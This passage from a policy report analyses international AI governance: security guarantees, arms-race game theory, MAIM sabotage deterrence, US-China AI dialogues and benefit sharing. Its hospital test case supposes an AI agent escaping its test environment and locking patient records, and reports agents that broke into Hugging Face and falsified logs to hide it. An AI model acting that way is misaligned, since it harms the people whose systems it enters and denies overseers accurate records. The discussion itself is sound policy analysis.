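Geographical limits may be easier than limits based on who started the war, because a weapon only has to detect its location. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that disable themselves when they enter a forbidden area. But the owner of such weapons could build others without the limit, so rivals would still want to inspect the whole arsenal.

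### Why leaders and laggards want different guarantees

Most ways of preserving the balance of power require the leading state to give up a major technological advantage, either by not developing it or by sharing it. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader keep most of the economic benefits. In the numerical example, the leading state gets 6.5 and the lagging state 3.5 under the sovereignty guarantee, compared with 6.0 and 4.0 under the balance-of-power guarantee. The difference for the leader would be larger if AI made the prize grow and a balance-of-power guarantee slowed that growth.

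The lagging state also has to consider when to bargain. It may still have considerable economic and military power today, but if it accepts a sovereignty guarantee and lets the leader continue, it gives up much of that power over time. If the guarantee later proves inadequate, it will be too weak to demand a better one. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging states to push early for a balance-of-power guarantee. The leader has an incentive to wait, since it can expect better terms later as long as nobody attacks in the meantime.

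The US government's stated aims in 2025 and 2026 leave little room for a balance-of-power guarantee. Jacob Helberg, the official behind the Pax Silica initiative, wants an edge that no competitor can overcome. In principle, Washington could pursue that edge and still offer a sovereignty guarantee. But Beijing would have to believe that a country seeking such an edge would never use it to threaten China's independence.

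### The lesson of the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons and had sent the last warheads to Russia by 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

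The memorandum's "assurances" amounted to an ordinary promise not to attack, with no penalty for breaking it. The signatories had to consult each other if questions arose. If Ukraine faced aggression or threats involving nuclear weapons, they had to seek action by the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

The case illustrates two problems that Patell and Guest describe. A state may break a promise because it has become more powerful and no longer fears the consequences, which they call the power-shift problem. It may also break one because its leaders, or their aims, have changed, which they call the type-shift problem. Boris Yeltsin signed for Russia in 1994, and Vladimir Putin was president when Russia broke the promise. AI could make both problems worse, because power might shift much faster and nobody has seen how leaders behave with so much of it.

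This is strong evidence against relying on a bare promise. It is weaker evidence against a guarantee that limits technology and includes inspections, which Ukraine never had. Ukraine also gave up its nuclear weapons, whereas China or Russia would keep theirs under a sovereignty guarantee and could threaten to retaliate if another state broke it. Their security would depend on whether those weapons still worked as a deterrent.

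### Technologies that nobody has thought of yet

Suppose the United States promises in 2027 not to build advanced missile defences. Ten years later, its AI systems invent a sensor that makes submarines easy to find. Chinese and Russian missile submarines are no longer safe, even though the United States has kept the exact terms of its promise.

The treaty could ban any technology that undermines a deterrent. But inspectors would then have to monitor a country's entire research system, and governments would have to agree on which discoveries were dangerous. Aarne and Petrie think this might become more feasible, though still intrusive and very difficult, if AI systems did most of the research on chips that could report on that research.

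Limiting the AI systems themselves wouldn't be enough either. Patell and Guest point out that an AI system might refuse to help with weapons but still contribute to science that an army can use. The sensor in the example might come from research on fish or ocean currents. A ban broad enough to prevent this would also block a lot of useful research.

An AI system that refused to threaten other states could still help build a successor that would not refuse, unless its developers also taught it to pass on the restriction. Nobody knows how to do this reliably, and it might be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct mistakes in an AI system's goals.

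### Can a leading state make its promise credible?

A state's words alone are weak evidence of its intentions, since a state that plans to dominate others would say the same things as one that doesn't. Governments often try to show that they are serious by making a sacrifice, but Patell and Guest show that this may not work here. Let *V* be the value of dominating a rival and *m* the value of what the state gives up. If the state gives up *m* whatever it does later, it ends up with *V* − *m* by dominating and −*m* by holding back. An aggressive state still prefers to dominate, and it will willingly give up *m* first to avoid an attack while it is getting stronger.

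The cost has to depend on whether the state keeps its promise. If it loses *m* only when it breaks the promise, it keeps the promise as long as *m* is at least *V*. Damage to its reputation is one such cost, but a state that no longer needs other countries may not care about its reputation. Patell and Guest also consider a material deposit. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The deposit would have to be enormous to match the value of dominating the world, and an aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force.

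*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes, more pessimistically, that no realistic commitment between states could change their incentives when survival is at stake. It also argues that the United States and China would both prefer not to develop superintelligence if doing so carried a significant risk of war or loss of control. On this view, an agreement not to build it would serve them better than promises to use it kindly.

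Patell and Guest accept that a credible promise would be very hard to make if rivals were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. But rivals may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would want to abuse it. If China put the chance of each at 50%, assuming the earlier ones held, the chance of being overpowered would be 12.5%, below the 19% at which the lagging state in the numerical example would fight. A promise might then be enough even if it only modestly reduced China's fear.

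This is a good reason to try several weaker measures, such as closer congressional oversight of first strikes or a public rule that American AI systems must respect other countries' sovereignty. But the reassurance may not last. If American AI advances so far that a decisive advantage looks likely, the first two doubts disappear, and reassurance depends mostly on the promise when the promise is hardest to believe.

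### When both sides would keep the agreement

An agreement between two rivals could last if neither meets Aarne and Petrie's condition for leaving, *W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* > 1. Here *W* is the value of winning the race, *d* is the risk of catastrophe and *p* is the first leaver's chance of winning. The value of staying is 1, which represents a world where the present balance of power continues and the states avoid the major risks. The model therefore assumes that a balance-of-power guarantee works.

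The 74% threshold in their main example assumes that *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10%. They choose 1.5 because *W* might be between 2 and 10 for a government that valued land and resources in simple proportion, but near 1 for a government that was content with what it had. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. A race without coordination would presumably be more dangerous, so a *d* of 10% is roughly consistent with that survey. If *d* is 5%, the threshold falls to 70%.

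If *d* is above 1 − 1/*W*, a state would lose by leaving even if it were certain to win. That limit is one third when *W* is 1.5 and one half when *W* is 2. Aarne and Petrie give the limit as 1/*W*, which doesn't follow from their own formula. When *W* is 4, for example, their limit implies that an agreement is safe at a 26% risk, but a state would gain by leaving if it had more than about a 34% chance of winning. The mistake doesn't affect the 74% figure.

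Getting states to join an agreement is harder than keeping them in it, because one state may already be well ahead. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a leader with an 80% chance of winning might join. With the values in their main example, however, racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, compared with 1 for the agreement, so it would stay out. It would join only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if the other state offered concessions that made the agreement worth at least 8% more to it. A sovereignty guarantee could be one such concession. If it raised the agreement's value to the leader to 1.2, the leader would stay in unless its chance of winning was above 89%.

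Aarne and Petrie discuss several limits of this simple model. It treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, although most governments would rather live under a rival's dominance than die in a nuclear war or be killed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, a state in the main example would need only about a 68% chance of winning to prefer racing, so the agreement would be less stable. The model also assumes that any detected violation ends the agreement. In reality, a government that refused a single inspection or ran a small secret data centre could try to rebuild trust by accepting stricter inspections for a time.

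The model's most serious limitation for a lagging state is that it assumes the value of staying in the agreement never changes. Under a sovereignty guarantee, a laggard might find the agreement worth 0.8 today but expect it to be worth only 0.2 once the leader's technology has undermined the laggard's deterrent. With the values in the main example, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 to a state with a one-in-five chance of winning, which is more than the 0.2 it expects from staying. So a state that would probably lose the race could still decide to leave while it had that chance.

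## International stability and the avoidance of races and war

Rivals can have a stable relationship without trusting each other or agreeing on how strong each may become. Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first, even when both think war is likely. Arms-race stability means that neither side gains by building faster.

Nuclear missiles give a simple example of crisis stability. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, a country that fires everything destroys 50 of its rival's missiles and has none left to face the other 50, so attacking first would be foolish. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 67 missiles and keep 33. Both countries then have a reason to fire first in a crisis,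 even if both prefer peace. The two countries are equally strong in both cases, so an even balance of power does not guarantee stability.

States can make their relations more stable without giving each other security guarantees. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their governments. The agreement did not limit weapons or include any promise about relative power. In 1971, they also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a nuclear war. These confidence-building measures lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. They can prevent a war that would start by mistake, but they are much less useful to a state that has correctly concluded that its rival will soon be able to dominate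 it.

AI could weaken both kinds of stability. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to speed up military decisions and act before its adversaries can. If both sides do this, leaders will have less time to find out whether a warning is false. If a small lead in AI can grow quickly, each side also has a reason to build faster.

American and Chinese officials also use "strategic stability" in a much looser sense. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) records that Trump and Xi agreed in May to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". They repeated the phrase in September, at a summit whose results included two giant pandas, coal sales and lower tariffs, according to the White House text in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The phrase describes good relations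 in general and doesn't commit either country to anything about first strikes or the speed of AI development.

### The race as two different games

The table shows a simple race between two states. Each number is what a state gets when it makes the choice in that row and its rival makes the choice in that column.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 4 | 1 |
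| The state races | 3 or 5 | 2 |

The outcome depends on whether the payoff from racing alone is 3 or 5. It might be 3 if the winner still faced a serious risk of war or of losing control of its AI, and 5 if the winner could expect to dominate its rival safely.

Suppose each state values the outcome at 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races while its rival holds back, 2 if both race, and 1 if it holds back while its rival races. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 4*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2 × (1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*. Holding back is at least as good as racing when *q* is 50% or more. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt. Both states would most like both to hold back, and they race only if they doubt that the other will.

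How confident a state must be that its rival will hold back depends on how bad it would be to hold back alone. If holding back alone is worth 0 instead of 1, the confidence required rises to 67%. If it is worth −4, because the state would lose its independence, the confidence required is 86%. A government can therefore prefer mutual restraint and still race against a rival that it thinks is 80% likely to hold back.

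If racing alone is worth 5, the state gains 1 by racing whatever its rival does (5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, or 2 instead of 1 if the rival races). This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance that the rival will hold back does not help. Restraint requires an expected penalty of at least 1 for racing. The penalty must therefore be at least 2 if inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a violation, and at least 5 if they have a 20% chance.

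An expected penalty of 2 that fell only on a state racing alone would cut the payoff for doing so from 5 to 3 but leave the payoff for mutual racing at 2. The states would be back in the trust dilemma, and each would still need to believe that the other would hold back. Sanctions and communication therefore complement each other, at least when nobody punishes two states that are both cheating.

Reassurance can even backfire. If mutual racing is so dangerous that its payoff is 0, and racing alone has a payoff of 5, the states are in a game of chicken. Each then does better by racing if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back, so a convincing promise of restraint gives the other side a reason to race.

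### Which game governments think they are in

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, because a superintelligence powerful enough to justify a race would also be powerful enough to provoke a war or escape control. Scher and Thiergart describe something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which developers keep the benefits while everyone shares the risk.

The two governments describe the race differently. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests he cares mostly about the ranking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American companies needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi said competition should be "a race of catching up with one another" and not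 a wrestling match with a loser, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). A country in second place would be likely to say this, so it is weak evidence of how China would act if it led.

Racing also doesn't show whether a government fears losing or wants to dominate, since either motive could lead it to race. A better test would be what it did if it could reliably watch its rival hold back. It would stop if it only feared losing and speed up if it wanted to dominate. Nobody can run this test on AI yet because neither country can monitor the other well enough.

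*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models AI teams that can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. In the model, the danger increases as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is only just behind has a strong reason to cut corners. The model is simple, and governments differ from its teams in many ways, but it suggests that rivals should begin by sharing safety methods and accident reports, since exact news of each other's progress could do harm.

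### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could restrain each other without a treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

On this argument, a state that built superintelligence first could either dominate the others or lose control of the system. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so they have a motive to stop it. They can find out about the project because it needs large data centres and many employees. They can also damage it, first with spies and covert tampering, then with open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally with missiles. The leading state knows this, so it doesn't try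 to build superintelligence.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. A nuclear power can wait because it threatens to retaliate after an attack, but a state that relies on MAIM has to act before its rival succeeds, and it loses if it waits too long. MAIM might therefore improve arms-race stability while making crises more dangerous.

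The threat of sabotage also has to be very reliable if the prize is large. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4, while racing alone is worth 5 if the project succeeds and 1 if a rival sabotages it. If sabotage works with probability *s*, racing against a rival that holds back is worth 5 − 4*s*, which is less than 4 once *s* is above 25%. If success is worth 50 because it would bring lasting dominance, racing is worth 50 − 49*s*, and sabotage has to work about 94% of the time to deter racing. Supporters could reply that saboteurs can try more than once. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of working, would stop the project about 97% of the time, but only if the rival noticed the project early enough to make all five.

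David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs clearer and earlier limits. A rival that waits until AI systems are improving themselves may have too little time to respond. If it acts much earlier, it might attack an ordinary commercial training run. One reply is that deterrence has often worked without an exact line, because a cautious government stays well away from a vague one. That seems right for governments that are already cautious, but a government that doubts the threat will keep testing it.

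**Hidden projects.** Rivals can't sabotage a project they haven't found, and MIRI isn't sure that intelligence services could find a small site. Barnett and Scher thought that if countries held each other back by threatening sabotage, stability would depend on whether they could see enough of each other's projects and damage them. Better algorithms make projects harder to find because they shrink the site a developer needs, which can leave nothing for a satellite to photograph. Defenders of MAIM can answer that a frontier project involves many people who talk, travel and use computers, so spies have other ways to find it. This is a good answer for today's companies, but a weaker one for a small military project where AI systems do most of the work.

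A country whose data centre is attacked cannot immediately tell whether the attack is limited or the start of a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states agree on an escalation ladder that places cyberattacks well below missile strikes, and build data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. Both measures would help, but the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubted in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds, and the difference in timing is a strong reason to agree with them.

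American behaviour is also hard to reconcile with the claim that MAIM is already in place. A deterred government would probably hide or moderate its ambitions, but US officials talk openly about an edge that no competitor can overcome. Perhaps Beijing thinks American dominance is still too far away to justify sabotage, or Washington doesn't believe the threat.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later defended deterrence as the best available option. Even if they are right, a state that relies on sabotage needs some way to tell its rival what it is and isn't doing. The United States and China have begun to set up a way to do this.

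### What the United States and China have agreed

None of their understandings on AI is a treaty, and they differ in how well anyone can document them.

| Date | Understanding | Public evidence | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written account of the Biden-Xi meeting | How much of the warning and planning AI may do |
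| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | A written text from each government | Agenda beyond an exchange of views |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | A written text from each government | What counts as an incident, who answers, and how quickly |
| September 2026 | Completion of a memorandum on military crisis communication | Chinese foreign ministry announcement | Its terms, and whether it will cover AI |
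| November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | Bessent's spoken account | "Major", "involved", and how it will work |

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's summary. The statement is easy to understand but covers only one decision. It does not rule out using AI to analyse radar signals or recommend targets, so a president could make the final decision based on an AI system's mistakes.

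After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). They held the first one in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent, who leads on relations with China, had worked with Vice Premier He Lifeng to create it. Economic officials have therefore been running a dialogue about dangers that include rogue AI agents and biological weapons. This arrangement let the two governments start regular meetings on AI quickly, but it also ties AI safety to tariffs.

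Trump and Xi then made the arrangement official in Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' texts, which match almost word for word. Both provide for a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The main difference is that the American text calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, while Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Because the texts otherwise match, they are good evidence that both governments made the same substantive commitment.

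Neither text makes the channel usable. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. More than six weeks later, in a speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were establishing. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. This could be valuable in a trust dilemma, because better tests help each country without revealing much about its lead.

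The dialogue's November round may not have been a separate event. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) treated the planned exchange as the leaders' meeting at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The leaders met there for about an hour on 19 November, with trade, Iran and Taiwan also on the agenda. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article mentions no expert session and no rules for the channel.

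The next day, Bessent told CNBC about a further understanding. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a major operation without a person involved.

These versions would permit different things. A warship might have a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would react too slowly. The first version seems to forbid this, while the other two probably allow it. Under the last one, a general who approved an operation would keep the pledge even if AI then chose every target. And a person can be "involved" without deciding much. Liao warned that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

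The evidence for this understanding is also much thinner than for the September texts. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks includes it. The Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) refers to human control of AI in general, without mentioning military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work. Xi may well have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, but if Chinese forces later delegated an attack to AI, Washington would have no shared text to cite.

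The military talks are a little further along. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon gave no details of specific agreements. The two countries already have military communication lines, but Beijing suspended one in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 they agreed to restore it, but they have used it little since.

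These steps mostly address crisis stability and do almost nothing for arms-race stability. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Trump did call in September for nuclear arms control talks with Russia and China, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that the September results may be close to the limit of what the US-China relationship allows.

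The existing arrangements between the United States and China also depend heavily on Trump and Xi. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem while the two of them led their countries. Trump's term ends in January 2029. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. That habit is more likely to survive a change of leaders if lower-level officials share it.

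### Test case: an AI agent in a foreign hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent. The agent gets out of its test environment, enters a Shanghai hospital's network and locks the patient records. Nobody told it to do this. The hospital turns ambulances away, and Chinese investigators trace the attack to servers in the United States.

Similar incidents have already happened. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

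The September texts don't assign anyone the duty to report incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The US agencies' practices for incidents with AI agents are voluntary. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but these reports don't go to whoever will answer the line to Beijing.

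The threshold for reporting an incident matters as much as the duty to report it. Triolo expects the trigger to be an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other online resources, whereas Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutting down. Under Chan's threshold, the company would have nothing to report if the agent only read some files, yet Chinese investigators might discover the intrusion and suspect preparations for a later attack. Triolo's threshold could overwhelm officials with reports of trivial intrusions. A workable compromise might be to report any unauthorised access to hospitals, power grids and military systems, but only serious harm elsewhere.

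A company may be the last to learn that its AI agents have carried out an attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered a week later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible. A Chinese hospital would notice within minutes that its records were locked, and Chinese rules give operators of critical infrastructure about an hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident. The Chinese government could therefore know about such an attack a week before the US government did.

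The first call would then come from Beijing, and the channel has to work for questions as well as warnings. It could go like this:

1. Chinese officials send the times of the attack and the addresses of the servers, and ask whether the agent is American.
2. US officials put the question to the cloud company and every large AI developer, which must answer within hours.
3. The developer stops the agent and keeps a copy of its records.
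4. US officials tell Beijing what happened and list every system the agent entered.

Technical staff could handle all of this. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would want both leaders told quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. An incident at one hospital probably falls below that level, though incidents at twenty hospitals on the same night might not.

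Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, pointed out that it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that it was not deliberately attacking. Suppose Beijing at first thinks that an accident and an attack are equally likely, and expects Washington to call within a day in 80% of accidents. An attacker might also call and claim an accident, so how much a call should reassure Beijing depends on how often it thinks an attacker would do that.

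| Chance that a deliberate attacker would also call | Probability of an accident after a call | Probability of an accident after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 10% | 89% | 18% |

If lying is easy, the call barely changes Beijing's mind. It is much more persuasive if it requires something an attacker would be reluctant to do, such as listing every compromised system and explaining how to remove the agent. A deliberate attacker that did this honestly would lose its access, though it could leave some systems off the list. Logs alone would be poor evidence, since the agents at Hugging Face falsified theirs. The American company would also resist handing over records that revealed how its model worked, and Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

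The last column shows a danger in creating the channel. The more Beijing trusts it, the more suspicious Washington's silence will seem. If the company takes a week to find its own agent and nobody asks it sooner, Washington will look guilty when it simply didn't know. Fast domestic reporting therefore has to be set up before the channel, or at least at the same time.

Sabotage of the kind MAIM relies on would make the problem worse. Covert sabotage works partly because the saboteur can deny it, and a government could plausibly blame an accident with one of its AI agents. If it were caught lying, it would find it much harder to convince anyone that a later accident was real.

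The channel also would not help much if the hospital were in Nairobi, because Kenya is not part of it. Kenyan officials, like those of other countries, would have to find the right person in Washington on their own.

The timing of an accident could matter most. During a dispute over Taiwan, Beijing would be most inclined to see an accident as an attack, and in the last such dispute it suspended the hotline. If technical staff ran the incident channel separately from the trade talks and the military lines, both governments would have less reason to cut it off in protest.

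## Benefit sharing

Benefit sharing is the transfer of gains from AI to states that would otherwise get less. Kenya, for example, has no company building frontier AI, but it could still suffer an accident with an American AI agent. Most countries are in a similar position. An agreement might make them safer, but they may also want a share of the income from AI.

*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes benefit sharing from the passive spread of AI through markets. When a bank in Nairobi buys a chatbot subscription at the normal price, that is trade. It becomes benefit sharing if the developer charges the bank less because of a promise to poorer countries, or if an international fund pays the bill.

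An agreement deserves credit only for gains that the market would not have brought anyway, and these may be smaller than they seem. People in most countries can already use some advanced AI systems for free, and the price of heavier use has fallen quickly. But *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries.

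### What states and companies can share

Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing money, access to AI systems, and the resources needed to build them. The three differ in what the recipient can do with them and in how easily the giver can take them back.

| What the giver shares | What the recipient gains | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Anything it can buy, including things unrelated to AI | Only future payments |
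| AI systems on the giver's computers | AI for its hospitals, schools and businesses | Yes, almost at once |
| Models to download | The same, plus the freedom to adapt them | No |
| Rented computing | The ability to train and run its own models | Yes, almost at once |
| AI chips | The same, in its own data centres | Hardly, but chips soon become outdated |
| Data and training methods | Help in building models, for example in local languages | No |
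| Skills | Engineers who can build and adapt AI | No, but the engineers may emigrate |

The resources a country needs to benefit from AI are often of little use individually. A country with chips but no engineers can't train a model, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of people were online in 2023. Many people who are offline would benefit more from an internet cable or a reliable power supply than from a cheaper chatbot.

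### The windfall clause

The best-known proposal for sharing money is aimed at companies. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a company promise to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The company would sign early, while such profits are still unlikely and the promise costs little. The donation would rise in steps, like income tax, as the company's profits grew relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

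| Part of the company's profits | Share it donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of gross world product | Nothing |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion ($24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

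O'Keefe and colleagues then estimate what signing would have cost in 2019. They assume a 1% chance that the company earns this much and then owes $488 billion every year forever, and they discount future payments by 10% a year. They arrive at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. But they discount by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. Dividing by 1.1, the usual method, gives about $980 million, more than twice that donor's gift. A company that put its chance of success at 10% would face an expected cost of nearly $10 billion, so the clause becomes harder to sign as the windfall becomes more likely.

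The clause would also do little for poorer countries in the near future. If gross world product is about $110 trillion, a company would owe nothing until its yearly profits passed $110 billion, and it would owe only $3 billion on profits of $410 billion.

Governments could tax these profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall, but note that the clause needs only the consent of companies, not of political majorities, and that it could send money abroad, which most taxes don't. They also worry that companies would find loopholes. OpenAI offers some evidence on whether such promises last. It originally capped investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to a non-profit. By early 2025, Dennis and colleagues were citing reports that it planned to drop this model to attract investors.

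### Three reasons to share, and who would receive

People may favour benefit sharing because it is fair and helps poor countries develop, because it gives states a reason to join an agreement or hold back on AI development, or because a narrower gap between states makes them less likely to fight or race. Each reason implies different recipients and terms.

| Reason | Main recipients | Terms | Suitable forms |
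|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and development | The poorest people | Few conditions | Money, internet access, tools for health and farming |
| Payment | States whose cooperation the others need | The benefit ends if the state breaks its obligations | Hosted systems, rented computing, money in instalments |
| Stability | States that fear the leader | Prompt, and hard to withdraw | Frontier systems, or the means to build them |

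*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions one argument from fairness, that everyone in the world should share the benefits of AI because everyone bears some of the risk. *Democratising AI* (2023) offers another, that AI companies profit from training data that people produced over centuries. Neither argument depends on what the recipient's government does. People whose government refuses to sign a treaty still bear the risk, and they or their ancestors may have written some of the data.

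The development argument for benefit sharing is that poorer countries need it. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI could leave them worse off if it replaces the cheap labour that poorer countries now sell. Some governments also want to build and regulate AI themselves so that they don't depend on foreign companies. They would want skills, data and computing power, not just money and cheap subscriptions, even if their own models were worse than the ones they could rent.

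Benefit sharing can also depend on the recipient doing something in return. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint international AI project that would distribute its benefits among participating member states. A country that stayed out would get nothing, even if it were very poor. Scholefield and colleagues note that sharing could also appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market.

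If the aim is stability, the most important recipients are rival powers rather than poor countries. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a United States with an extremely dominant position in AI might share some benefits with its competitors to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. Shared models could then serve as a power guarantee, and China would be the main recipient.

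A single benefit can serve two of these aims, but the parties may later disagree about which one it served. Suppose the United States gives an African government discounted access to a frontier model. The government sees the discount as compensation for the risks its people bear, while the United States sees it as payment for supporting export controls. If the government then votes against those controls at the UN and the United States ends the discount, both will feel cheated.

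### What it costs to get a state to join

Suppose a state could run its own AI programme, which costs 2 and has a 30% chance of yielding 10. The programme is worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 to the state. Joining an agreement would require the state to give up the programme, but would also reduce the risk of a disaster, and the state values that reduction at 0.5. The other members therefore have to offer at least another 0.5 to make joining as good as staying out.

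That assumes the state gets the lower risk only by joining, but safety is hard to withhold from outsiders. If members' restraint makes the whole world safer, the state can stay out, keep its programme and still benefit from the lower risk, for a total value of 1.5. Joining without a payment is still worth only 0.5, so the smallest sufficient transfer doubles to 1. If an outsider gets a share *s* of the benefit from lower risk, the transfer has to be at least 0.5 + 0.5*s*.

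| Situation | Smallest sufficient transfer |
|---|---|
| Only members enjoy the lower risk | 0.5 |
| Outsiders enjoy half of it | 0.75 |
| Outsiders enjoy all of it | 1 |
| The same, and the state expects to receive only half of what the others promise | 2 |
| Outsiders enjoy all of it, and better algorithms have cut the cost of the state's programme to 1 | 2 |

Penalties reduce the transfer needed. If trade restrictions leave an outsider 0.4 worse off, the transfer in the third row falls from 1 to 0.6. This is one reason to combine shared benefits with the trade rules that Trager and colleagues propose.

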